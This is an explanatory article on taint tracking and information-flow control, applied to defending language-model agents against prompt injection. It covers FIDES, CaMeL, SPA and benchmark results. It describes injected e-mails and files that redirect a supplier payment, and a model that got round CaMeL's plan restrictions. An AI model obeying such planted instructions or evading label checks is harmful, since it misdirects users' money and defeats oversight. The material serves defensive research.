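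TaintDroid makes the opposite error with arrays: it treats an array's length as clean even when the array is tainted. Halvar Flake (2009) asked in *Re: Static Analysis part 5*, a message to a security mailing list, whether the length of a tainted string is tainted. Under noninterference, it is tainted if an outsider could have made the string longer or shorter. If the tracker treated that length as clean, the outsider could get any number past it by sending that many characters.

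### A register cleared by XOR

Programs use the x86 instruction `xor eax, eax` to clear a register. It compares the register with itself bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever the bits differ, so the result is always 0. If the register held untrusted data, the join still labels the result untrusted, because untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

This is the x − x problem again, but here the instruction uses the same register for both operands, so the tracker can detect that they are identical. TaintCheck recognises this XOR and the corresponding subtraction and marks the result clean. It doesn't recognise longer sequences of instructions that always give the same result, so it over-taints their output.

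Splitting an instruction into parts can hide the fact that its result doesn't depend on tainted data. Yan and Yin's *SoK: On the Soundness and Precision of Dynamic Taint Analysis* discusses an ARM instruction that computes x AND (NOT y). If both operands are the same register, the result is always 0. But a tracker that handles the NOT and the AND separately loses the relation between the values, so it tags the 0 as tainted.

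Their other example is multiplication. A single tainted bit times 9 is either 0000 or 1001 in binary, so only the two outer bits of the result depend on it. If a program multiplies by 3 twice instead, the tracker tags both bits of the intermediate result. It then has to allow for all four values of those bits, although only 00 and 11 can occur, so it tags all four bits of the answer. If the rule for each step is sound, the combined result is always sound too, but it may not be exact even when every rule is.

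### A tainted index into a clean table

The third line of the query program, which converts the name to capitals, could lose the taint. A common way to convert letters is to look each one up in a table. The visitor's "n" selects an entry, and the program copies the "N" it finds there. That entry is a constant from the program, so a tracker that copies only the entry's tag marks the "N" clean. The visitor's whole text comes out in capitals marked clean, so the attack on the database succeeds. Newsome and Song acknowledge this gap in TaintCheck and give the example of Microsoft's IIS web server, which used a table to translate incoming text into Unicode.

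The remedy is to give the result the join of the entry's tag and the index's tag. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) arrived at this rule by generating random programs for a small model computer and comparing pairs of runs, which exposed a loading rule that ignored the address's label. TaintDroid also includes the index's tag, partly because of how Android's version of Java handled small numbers. When a program needed a number between −128 and 127 as an object, Java fetched a ready-made one from a table, so without the index's tag, a tainted 1 would have come back clean.

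Writing to a tainted address causes a similar problem. In another of the random programs, memory holds two zeros, and the program writes a trusted 1 to an address that is either 0 or 1, depending on tainted data. Memory then holds either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so anyone who reads it learns the address, but the faulty rule labelled both cells trusted. TaintDroid's rule for writing to an array also leaves out the index's tag, so it would miss the same leak.

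### The dispute over pointer tainting

In pointer tainting, a tracker takes the taint of addresses into account. Researchers have used it to follow private data through suspected malware and to detect attacks that corrupt a program's memory. But once a pointer to a large structure is tainted, everything the program reads through it becomes tainted too. Enck and colleagues warn of a taint explosion if the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its local variables, wrongly becomes tainted.

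In 2009, Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos argued that false positives and false negatives are inherent in pointer tainting. They considered it fundamentally unsuitable for automatically detecting keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. They allowed that it might have some value against memory corruption, though not on the common x86 processors. A rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), argues that many of their objections apply only to malware analysis and that the technique is still promising against memory corruption. Slowinska and Bos kept to their position in *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), though its subtitle grants that "we all see the point of tainting". The disagreement was mainly about memory corruption, since the rebuttal did little to defend using pointer tainting to detect keyloggers.

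### Native code outside the tracker

A tracker built into an interpreter can't track code that runs outside it. Android apps often call native methods, written in C or C++, and TaintDroid lets these run untracked and sets the tags when they return. If a method takes and returns only numbers and strings, its result gets the join of its arguments' tags. This rule automatically covered 913 of the 2,844 native methods that Enck and colleagues counted in Android. The others involve objects, and these methods can lose taint unless someone has listed their flows by hand. TaintDroid also blocks native libraries that come with apps, because their code could tamper with the tags.

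The two-run test for noninterference can expose errors in hand-written rules. *Sdft* (2021), a tracker for compiled programs, applies the test to library functions, using random tainted inputs. In one example, a function copies tainted text into the ID field of a student record, and the test checks that the score in the same record doesn't change. Passing many trials makes a rule more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

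*Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model writes the rules for methods in the Go programming language and a separate tool checks them. The language model writes each rule once, but the check has to run again whenever the program changes. The evaluation covered 2,535 methods. The checker isn't sound for code that manipulates memory directly or inspects its own structure while running, and Go's standard library contains both.

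### Checking the rules with 600,000 programs

Yan and Yin applied the two-run test to single bits. They say that information flows from an input bit to an output bit if, in some machine state, flipping the input bit changes the output bit. They call a tagging rule precise if it never over-taints.

Researchers described 26 arithmetic and logic instructions as formulas, then used an automated solver to check whether information could flow between each of 102,064 pairs of input and output bits. The checks took just under 14 hours in total. In addition, for example, a bit can affect its own position and every higher one because of carrying. Adding 1 to a tainted bit gives 01 or 10, so both digits of the sum depend on the tainted bit. A rule that taints only the matching position misses the higher digit, and the default rule in libdft, an existing tracker, made this mistake. Yan and Yin compared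 19 published trackers and report that all the systems they surveyed were unsound or imprecise.

Precise rules often depend on the operands' values as well as their tags. In an AND, a clean 0 makes the result 0 whatever the other bit is, so the result can stay clean. This is the exception for multiplying by zero, applied to single bits. The solver confirmed that this rule is sound and precise for numbers of up to 256 bits.

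Yan and Yin built the rules into a tracker called SPITA, then wrote a second tool, VITA, to check that SPITA followed them. They used more than 600,000 test programs, which other researchers had generated automatically to exercise over 800 x86 instructions. SPITA ran each program with random starting taints and logged every instruction's operands, results and tags. For each entry in the log, VITA kept the clean bits fixed and used a solver to check whether any choice of the tainted bits could change each output bit. It then compared the solver's answers with SPITA's tags. This took more than 16 days with 80 copies of VITA running in parallel.

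The check found errors in the code for AND and ADD, both with the same cause. SPITA computed the tag after the instruction had run, when the result had overwritten one of the operands. In the logged AND, that operand had a clean 1 in one position, which lets a tainted bit through. The result put a 0 there, which seemed to block the taint, so SPITA marked a tainted bit as clean. An attacker might have been able to exploit this error. It appears only for certain combinations of values, so a few hand-written tests could easily have missed it.

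VITA's check leaves out tainted addresses, because such an address could refer to any place in memory and no practical formula can represent that. The check therefore can't settle the dispute over pointer tainting. In another experiment relevant to the dispute, Yan and Yin typed tainted commands into Windows and Linux with pointer tainting switched on, then counted the tainted bytes in memory. After the Linux command `ls`, SPITA had tainted 350 bytes and TEMU, an older tracker, had tainted 34,923. Since both used pointer tainting, much of the spread in TEMU probably came from its other rules. For two of the six Linux commands, however, SPITA tainted slightly more bytes than TEMU.

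SPITA also detected all 117 keyloggers in a separate test. The test included only malware, so it couldn't measure how many harmless programs would also trigger the alarm, which was the main worry about using pointer tainting this way.

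## How the rule applies to a language model's context

Any part of a language model's context can affect any part of its reply, so information-flow control treats each model call as a single operation that combines everything in the context. The reply gets the join of all the labels, which means one outside e-mail taints everything the model writes afterwards. Most designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

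### A model call as a single operation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes probabilities for the next token from all the tokens before it, picks one, appends it and repeats. Even the first token of a reply can depend on any token in the context. If the context consists of messages m₁ to mₙ and the model's reply is r, the anti-laundering invariant requires

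ℓ(r) ⊒ ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ).

Costa and colleagues also include the label of the tool descriptions, since the model receives those too.

A tracker could in principle follow taint through the arithmetic inside the model, as other trackers follow it through x86 instructions, but this would gain almost nothing. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer mixes every position in the text with a weighted sum of the earlier positions. The weights are rarely exactly zero, so taint from an e-mail would reach every later position in the first layer.

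Inspecting the reply doesn't help much either. Suppose the model reads the fraudster's e-mail and then proposes to pay Northfield €4,200 into the account listed in the company record. Every argument matches trusted data, but the e-mail may still be the reason for the payment. For example, it could have falsely claimed that an earlier transfer had failed, causing the company to pay twice. In *RTBAS*, which describes another system that labels agents' data, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that anything in the history could influence the next tool call, and that nobody can directly observe whether it did. They try to estimate which parts mattered. This gives lower labels but makes security depend on the estimate.

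The model's replies also join the context, so the context's label can only rise during a conversation. This is MITRE's low-water mark applied to a conversation instead of a running process. Two newer systems build the rule into a programming language. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small language for writing agents. LLMbda labels a conversation with the upper bound of the labels on all the messages sent to the model, and runs any code in the model's reply under that label. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* uses LIO, an existing Haskell library in which a program's current label rises to cover everything it reads.

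### The payment, message by message

Costa and colleagues' system is called FIDES. Ordinary code runs its loop, and a component called the planner decides at each turn whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. The simplest planner stores the conversation with a single context label. Whenever a message arrives, the planner appends it and sets

ℓ(context) := ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(message).

If the model replies with a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get the reply's label. The loop then checks these labels against the tool's policy. For a consequential action such as a payment, the strict policy requires the join of these labels to be trusted. The call's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

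For the Northfield payment, the labels develop like this:

| New message | Its label | Context label afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's instructions and the employee's request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The model's call to look up the supplier record | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The supplier record | trusted, confidential | trusted, confidential |
| The model's call to fetch the latest e-mail from Northfield | trusted, confidential | trusted, confidential |
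| The e-mail with the invoice | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |
| The model's call to pay €4,200 into the account on the invoice | untrusted, confidential | The loop refuses the call |

The e-mail was not confidential when it arrived. It is labelled confidential because the supplier record was already in the model's context when the model wrote the call that fetched the e-mail, and a call's result can depend on what the call contains.

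The loop would block even a payment to the account in the company's own record, because the decision to pay and all three arguments carry the same context label. It would have allowed the same payment before the assistant opened the mailbox.

A refusal needn't end the task. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, the loop returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, so the model can try something else. They also treat answers to the user as harmless by default, so the assistant can still tell the employee what the invoice says.

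### Hidden variables and the quarantined model

The full version of FIDES keeps the context trusted by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the label of each field with the context label. If a field is more restricted, the planner stores its contents in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_email_0.body`. The model can use this name as an argument in a later tool call, and the planner replaces it with the stored value and its label just before the call runs.

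Hiding the text respects the invariant because the model never receives it. Suppose the assistant runs twice, once with Northfield's genuine invoice and once with the fraudster's. The model receives the same characters both times, so its next call can't depend on which invoice arrived.

That argument covers only what the planner hides. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES replaced the untrusted fields of each e-mail but left the list of e-mails visible, and an outsider can make that list longer by sending another message. TaintDroid has a similar weakness because it treats array lengths as clean.

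An earlier type of planner hid every tool result. FIDES hides only data that would raise the context label, so the model can still read most of what it's allowed to see. In the tests, FIDES considered only integrity when deciding what to hide. Under that setting, the model could read the confidential supplier record, and only the e-mail would be hidden in a variable.

But the account number is somewhere in the text of the e-mail, and something has to read the text to find it. FIDES uses a second model for this, following the dual-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but doesn't read untrusted data. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. In FIDES, the planner's model can send the quarantined model a question about one or more variables. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join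 of the context and every variable the question used. After looking up the supplier record, the assistant could then make these calls:

```
read_email(from="Northfield Paper")
query_llm("Extract the account number", #read_email_0.body)
pay("Northfield Paper", 4200, #query_llm_0)
```

An instruction hidden in the e-mail can still change the quarantined model's answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that tells the model to produce an empty summary, and a fraudster could tell it to return a particular account number. But the instruction can't start a payment that the employee never requested, because the answer stays in a variable that the planner's model doesn't read.

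The rule allows a quarantined model to keep its tools. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a sub-agent that reads untrusted data keeps its tools, but label checks limit which ones it may still use. For example, it can draft a message and return it under a label, and the main agent can pass the draft on without reading it. Garby and colleagues get the same isolation with two commands, one that works in a temporary copy of the conversation and one that clears it. In both systems, the dual-model pattern is one of several ways to use labels.

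### Separate labels for the call and its arguments

With hidden variables, the parts of the payment call have different labels. The decision to pay, the supplier's name and the amount are trusted, and only the account number is untrusted. A policy can then set a separate limit for each part. In Costa and colleagues' example, an agent may send a message only if both the recipient and the decision to send it are trusted, but the text may come from a web search.

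A policy can block a payment prompted by a hidden instruction by checking the label on the decision to pay, but it must also check the label on the argument to catch a false account number. If it checked only the decision's label, it would allow the Northfield fraud, because the employee did ask for the payment.

Costa and colleagues use such a policy in most of their worked examples, and note that a stricter one could also require trusted arguments. They report that the policies in their benchmark tests did not check arguments, so the results are good evidence about hidden instructions but much weaker evidence about false account numbers.

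The stricter policy still blocks the payment even with separate labels, but the employee has to confirm only the account number. With a single context label, the system couldn't tell them which part of the payment was in doubt.

Variables are not enough for every task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data turns out to be. Paying the invoice qualifies, since the account number can travel in a variable. "Do everything on my to-do list that is due today" does not, because the planner has to know what the list contains before it can choose its tools. For such tasks, the model can ask FIDES to reveal a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. (A policy may make an exception for very small answers, such as yes or no.)

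### Tracking values through generated code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also combines a privileged and a quarantined model, but its privileged model writes the plan as a program. It uses a form of Python and sees only the user's request. CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program and tracks labels on its values. For Northfield, the program might look like this:

```
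record  := get_supplier("Northfield Paper")
email   := latest_email("Northfield Paper")
account := ask_quarantined("Extract the account number", email)
pay(record.name, record.owed, account)
```

The join works one line at a time here, as it did for the database query. The e-mail and the account number are untrusted, while the name and the amount stay trusted. No context label needs tracking, because the privileged model finished its work before any untrusted data arrived.

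The tracker now has to handle every feature of the programming language correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several mistakes in CaMeL's. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a string template gave a trusted string, the simplest form of laundering. The interpreter also misses some flows through branches that the program doesn't take. Taint can also be lost outside the interpreter, when a program fails and the privileged model receives an error message and tries again. The new attempt starts with clean labels, even though the error may have depended on untrusted data. CaMeL censors the messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee.

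According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference between the systems is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on tool results, while a FIDES agent may look at them if it accepts a tainted context. CaMeL's programs can contain branches, but the model has to write them in advance. This is a problem for requests such as "read this file and follow its instructions", where the model can't tell from the request what the program should do. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL, a model got around this by writing a loop with a branch for every available tool. The file's contents could then determine which tools were used, and with policy checks switched off, an attacker's instruction got through.

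### FIDES on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Costa and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, and paired each task with every goal in the same environment. The attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, and is assumed to know which tools the agent has.

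With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without defences. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the model from revealing a hidden variable's text and obeying it. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, or against the basic agent with a context label and policy checks.

These counts come from a manual review by Costa and colleagues, who rejected all three successes that AgentDojo's own scoring found against the full system. Across all systems, the cases they rejected were blocked calls, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed some text but not the agent's actions. They also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, which a real deployment can't do because it doesn't know in advance where the attacks are. The count of zero shows that the enforcement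 works when the labels are right.

The checks also block legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

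With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With GPT-4o, FIDES did not outperform the basic planner on travel tasks. Many travel tools are allowed in an untrusted context, so the checks don't lower the basic planner's score, while the model's mistakes with variables lower FIDES's score. With o1, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%.

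Some of the remaining failures are unavoidable under these policies. About 44% of the banking tasks are data dependent, and many require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file taints the context before the agent can pay anyone.

One banking task shows that a trusted context doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. The user asked the agent to change the password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines but showed their amounts and dates, which were trusted. The model treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and no policy was violated.

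### CaMeL and its competitors

Two other teams reran CaMeL in 2026 with its policy checks off and on. Garby and colleagues used the 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. The tests for *Language-Based Agent Control* used the 21 Slack tasks, with one attempt at each. These are the numbers completed without an attack:

| Tasks and model | Checks off | Checks on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
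| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack, GPT 5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

With the checks on, CaMeL completed roughly half as many banking tasks and about a third as many Slack tasks as it did with them off. No attack succeeded in the banking runs that finished. But even with the checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 finished banking runs under attack, and none of the Slack attacks succeeded.

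Most banking attacks fail whether or not the system tracks labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that a sensible plan for the user's task would never use. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, a program written in advance contains no payment for the attacker to redirect. Labels can make a difference mainly in the other 47 pairs.

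Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in LLMbda. LLMbda always enforces its labels and has a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Randori first tests and corrects its code on an artificial copy of the world, without reading anything untrusted, and only then runs the code on real data. Across three models and three repetitions, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with CaMeL's 18.

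This comparison slightly favors Randori, because its model is allowed to write endorsements, which let chosen untrusted values through, into the plan before seeing any outside data. Without that ability, Randori completed 30 of 48 tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5, down from 36 and 31. That is still more than CaMeL completed with checks, though each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points or more.

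Both successful attacks on Randori were versions of the Northfield fraud. In each, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed the contents, so the labels no longer stopped the payment. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it couldn't have made a genuine payment of this kind either. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers encountered the same case in their evaluation and placed it outside their threat model.

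The Slack attacks have become too easy to resist to separate good defences from bad ones. In the tests for *Language-Based Agent Control*, all four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack without any policy. The researchers therefore simulated a model that always follows injected instructions, which is a better test of the invariant because the invariant is supposed to hold however badly the model behaves. Whenever a sub-agent in their own system, ELBA, received an injected instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with the untrusted input. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, ELBA resisted the attack in all 735 runs for each model, but completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without them.

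### Planners that know the labels

The model in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it can taint its context unnecessarily. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The list contained untrusted data, which tainted the context and blocked the rest of the task.

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to prevent this. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the model can see the current context label. Before revealing a variable, the model is meant to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data then, so the user can approve once instead of approving each later action separately.

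In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. PRUDENTIA's model wrote in its plan that neither part required a consequential action. It revealed the appointment descriptions, which made the context untrusted, and finished without asking the user anything. If the request had included a payment, there would have been a reason to make it before revealing the descriptions.

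Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent would have to ask for help. They counted the calls that failed a policy check in successful runs, on the assumption that a person would approve them. Their basic agent needs approval for every consequential call. With GPT-5, the AgentDojo results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
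| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with a context label | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two agents follow the same steps, so the label alone removed about a fifth of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. PRUDENTIA removed most of the remaining approvals. The last three rows use the same security rules, and the improvement comes from better planning around them.

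The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. The extra planning also increased the average input on banking tasks with o4-mini from about 5,400 tokens to 31,900, though the system could reuse most of these from a cache.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Between 15% and 61% of attacks succeeded against the basic agent, depending on the model and the site. But the users' tasks in WASP are posting a comment or upvoting a post. The agent can do both without reading any untrusted text, so WASP is close to the best case for hidden variables.

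### Microsoft's integrations

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, a blog post from 20 May 2026, announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer turns FIDES on in the agent's configuration. After each tool call, its code moves untrusted content into variables and updates the context label. Before each call, it checks the call against the policy. If the call violates the policy, FIDES either blocks it or sends it to a person, depending on the settings.

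Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users must turn it on with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. Copilot CLI then keeps a context label, raises it after each tool result and attaches it to every tool call. The built-in policies cover only some of GitHub's tools, and none from other providers.

An agent and an outside tool need a common format to pass labels between them. Microsoft puts the labels in the metadata of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Software that doesn't support the labels can ignore them. A label can cover a whole call or a single argument. In Microsoft's sample request to post in a Teams channel, the whole call is labeled untrusted, but the message text is labeled trusted and readable by only two named people.

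The sample policy for this tool allows the post if the context is trusted. If the context is not trusted, the policy looks up the channel's members and allows the post if all of them may read the text. If any of them may not, it prompts the user and lists the people who would gain access.

Most tools don't supply labels yet, so Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool. A cruder option is to assume that all of a call's arguments flow into its result, and to mark anything from an open-ended source, such as the web, as untrusted. Either way, the labels are only as reliable as the software that assigns them, and Kolluri and colleagues assume in their threat model that the tools are honest.

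In Microsoft's example of Alex's inbox, the context label stops the assistant from answering Marco on its own once it has read Priya's sales figures. If Priya had copied Marco on her e-mail, the label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have sent the reply without Alex's approval. The label depends only on what the assistant has read, so even a reply that just suggested a time for lunch would need Alex's approval if Priya's e-mail was in the context and Marco was not among its readers.

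Products with this kind of protection were still rare in 2026. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agents as of April, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. None used trust labels, although eight of the research papers in the survey proposed them. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, fifteen ask for approval while running, and fourteen let users write policies.

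The survey predates Microsoft's announcements, but including them might not have changed its count. Copilot CLI's support is experimental, and Wang and colleagues looked for labels that users apply themselves. Microsoft leaves the labelling to tools and developers, which may help adoption. Wang and colleagues think labels have failed to catch on mainly because people don't naturally think about data in terms of lattices and flows. They also describe how a single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, until users start approving them without reading. A system that tracks labels in the background could spare users most of those requests without requiring them to understand lattices.

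## Taint that passes through decisions

The CaMeL program for paying Northfield ran the same four lines whatever the e-mail contained, so joining labels line by line was enough. Many programs instead test a value to decide what to do next. Untrusted data can then influence a result even though the program never computes the result from it.

### A copy made of constants

Denning illustrated the problem with the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Suppose a is untrusted, its value is 0 or 1, and the program first sets b to 1:

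```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

At the end, b equals a. If a is 0, the second line sets b to 0. If a is 1, the assignment doesn't run and b is still 1, which reveals just as much about a. But the program stores only constants in b, and constants are trusted, so a tracker that joins the labels of operands marks b as trusted in both cases. Perl, TaintCheck and TaintDroid all have this gap.

Denning distinguished two kinds of flow. An explicit flow copies or computes with data, as in `b := a`. An implicit flow passes information through a decision that depends on the data. In `if a = 0 then b := c`, information flows explicitly from `c` to `b` only when `a` is 0, but implicitly from `a` to `b` whatever the value of `a`.

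### The program-counter label

A computer's program counter holds its current position in the program. In the early 1970s, J. S. Fenton at the University of Cambridge proposed giving this position a label too. Fenton's design, the Data Mark Machine, was a simple abstract computer with a tag on each piece of storage. Its program-counter label, pc, is the label of the decisions that led execution to the current step. When the program enters a branch or loop with condition c, the machine saves the old label and sets

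pc := pc ⊔ ℓ(c).

When the branch ends, the machine restores the saved label. Inside nested branches, pc is the join of the labels of all the conditions. The rule for a value z computed from x₁ to xₙ becomes

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ) ⊔ pc.

In Denning's example, the constant 0 is trusted, but pc is untrusted inside the branch, so the assignment makes b untrusted.

On Fenton's original machine, each variable's label was fixed. If the joined label could not flow to the variable, the machine skipped the assignment. Fenton proved this secure, even though the machine checked only the assignments it reached. Suppose b must stay trusted. If a is 0, the machine skips `b := 0`, and if a is 1, the program never reaches that assignment. b ends as 1 either way, so it reveals nothing about a.

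### The branch that did not run

Most of the trackers described so far let a variable's label change with its contents. The program-counter label is then no longer enough, as Fenton showed with this program, in which a is untrusted:

```
b := false
c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| Step | Run with a = true | Run with a = false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two lines | b and c are false and trusted | b and c are false and trusted |
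| `if not a then c := true` | Does not assign; c stays false and trusted | Assigns; c is true and untrusted |
| `if not c then b := true` | Assigns; b is true and trusted | Does not assign; b stays false and trusted |

In both runs, b ends up equal to a with a trusted label. When a is true, c is still false only because of a, but no assignment ran that could have raised c's label. When a is false, c gets the right label, but the program then skips the assignment to b. A monitor that tracks only the statements executed in one run can't label c correctly when a is true, because that requires information about what the other branch would have done.

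Denning pointed out that the problem remains even if labels are never lowered. If one process runs the lines that involve a and another later runs the lines that set b, the second process starts with a clean program-counter label, and c's label doesn't reflect the decision. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the period, had this flaw. Two agents that share a file could have it too, if the first agent leaves the file unchanged because of untrusted text.

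### Stopping the run

One remedy, the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, is to stop the program when it tries to assign to a trusted variable under an untrusted decision. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, used this check to track information flow in JavaScript without analysing the program in advance. In Fenton's program, the run with a = false stops at the assignment to c. Only the run with a = true finishes, so a trusted b is always true.

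The rule also stops harmless programs. In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, Austin and Flanagan describe a function that changes a variable only for some values of a secret, then ignores the variable and returns the constant `true`. The result reveals nothing, but the rule stops the run if the secret triggers the change. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues also object that the rule ends a program even if the program never uses the variable again.

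Austin and Flanagan's more permissive rule allows the assignment but gives the variable a third label, "partially leaked", which means that the variable may have a less restricted label in another run. The program can copy and store the value, and it stops only if it uses the value in a further decision. The rule would still stop Fenton's program, but one line later. A programmer can prevent the stop by adding code that raises the variable's label in every run, just before the second test. Software can find where these changes are needed during testing, but the program has no security guarantee until they are made.

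Russo and Sabelfeld argue in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that if labels can change and a monitor examines only the current run, it must either miss some flows or stop some programs that an analysis of the whole program text would accept.

### Checking every branch in advance

The other remedy is to examine all the branches before running any of them. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) builds this check into a compiler, using fixed labels that the programmer declares. For each `if` statement, the compiler joins the labels of the variables in the condition to get the condition's label. It then finds every variable that either branch could change, and requires that the condition's label be allowed to flow to each variable's label. With just two labels, trusted and untrusted, an untrusted condition may not control an assignment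 to a trusted variable.

In Fenton's program, the check requires the programmer to declare c untrusted because of the third line, and then b because of the fourth, regardless of which assignments would run. The check adds no work at run time, and a program that passes cannot leak data by deliberately triggering security violations.

As a result, the compiler rejects some safe programs. Denning and Denning give the example `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`. The assignment can never run, but the compiler still treats it as a flow from z to y. No compiler could avoid all such mistakes, because judging `if f(x) halts then y := 0` exactly would require deciding whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes, which is impossible in general.

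Errors also create implicit flows, because the lines after a possible error run only if the error doesn't happen. Denning and Denning solve this by disabling all error handling except where the program states what to do, so that the compiler can check those statements too.

### SPA's check on agent plans

SPA, published in August 2026, applies the same idea to an agent's plan. Girrens and Wang have the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with six kinds of step, including a condition with two branches and a loop over a list. A condition can use only eight simple operators, such as "equals" and "less than", so a program can determine exactly which data the condition depends on.

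At a condition, SPA's checker joins the condition's label to pc and checks both branches under the new label. For a loop, it joins the list's label to pc. Each tool call gets the join of pc and its arguments' labels. If this label violates the tool's policy, SPA rejects the whole plan, even if the call is in a branch that would never have run.

Nobody can write Fenton's program in this language, because a plan can't assign a new value to an existing variable, and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. Fenton proposed a similar repair for the Data Mark Machine, as did Gat and Saal. At the end of a branch, the machine would restore the old value and label of any variable whose label had risen. When SPA rejects a plan, it also never sends the model the reason or prompts it for another plan. This avoids CaMeL's problem with error messages that reach the model through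 an untracked retry, but one rejection ends the request.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model, the checks reduced successful attacks from 4 in 949 runs to none. When there was no attack, they also lowered the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. SPA keeps the labels of results that it stores for later requests. When Girrens and Wang split the tasks across several requests, the checks lowered the completion rate by a similar amount, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

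Implicit flows seem to cause little of this loss. Most rejected plans passed an untrusted tool result as an argument to a tool that required trusted data, which is an explicit flow. Girrens and Wang classified only 9 of the 97 tasks as having a condition that determines whether a later action happens.

### Clean arguments and a tainted choice

Suppose the employee says: "If Northfield's e-mail says the invoice is overdue, pay what we owe into the account in our records." The plan might be:

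```
record  := get_supplier("Northfield Paper")
email   := latest_email("Northfield Paper")
overdue := ask_quarantined("Is the invoice overdue?", email)
if overdue then pay(record.name, record.owed, record.account)
```

All three arguments to the payment call are trusted, but whoever wrote the e-mail decides whether the company pays. A tracker that checks only arguments allows the call. A program-counter label marks the call itself as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted decision blocks it or asks a person.

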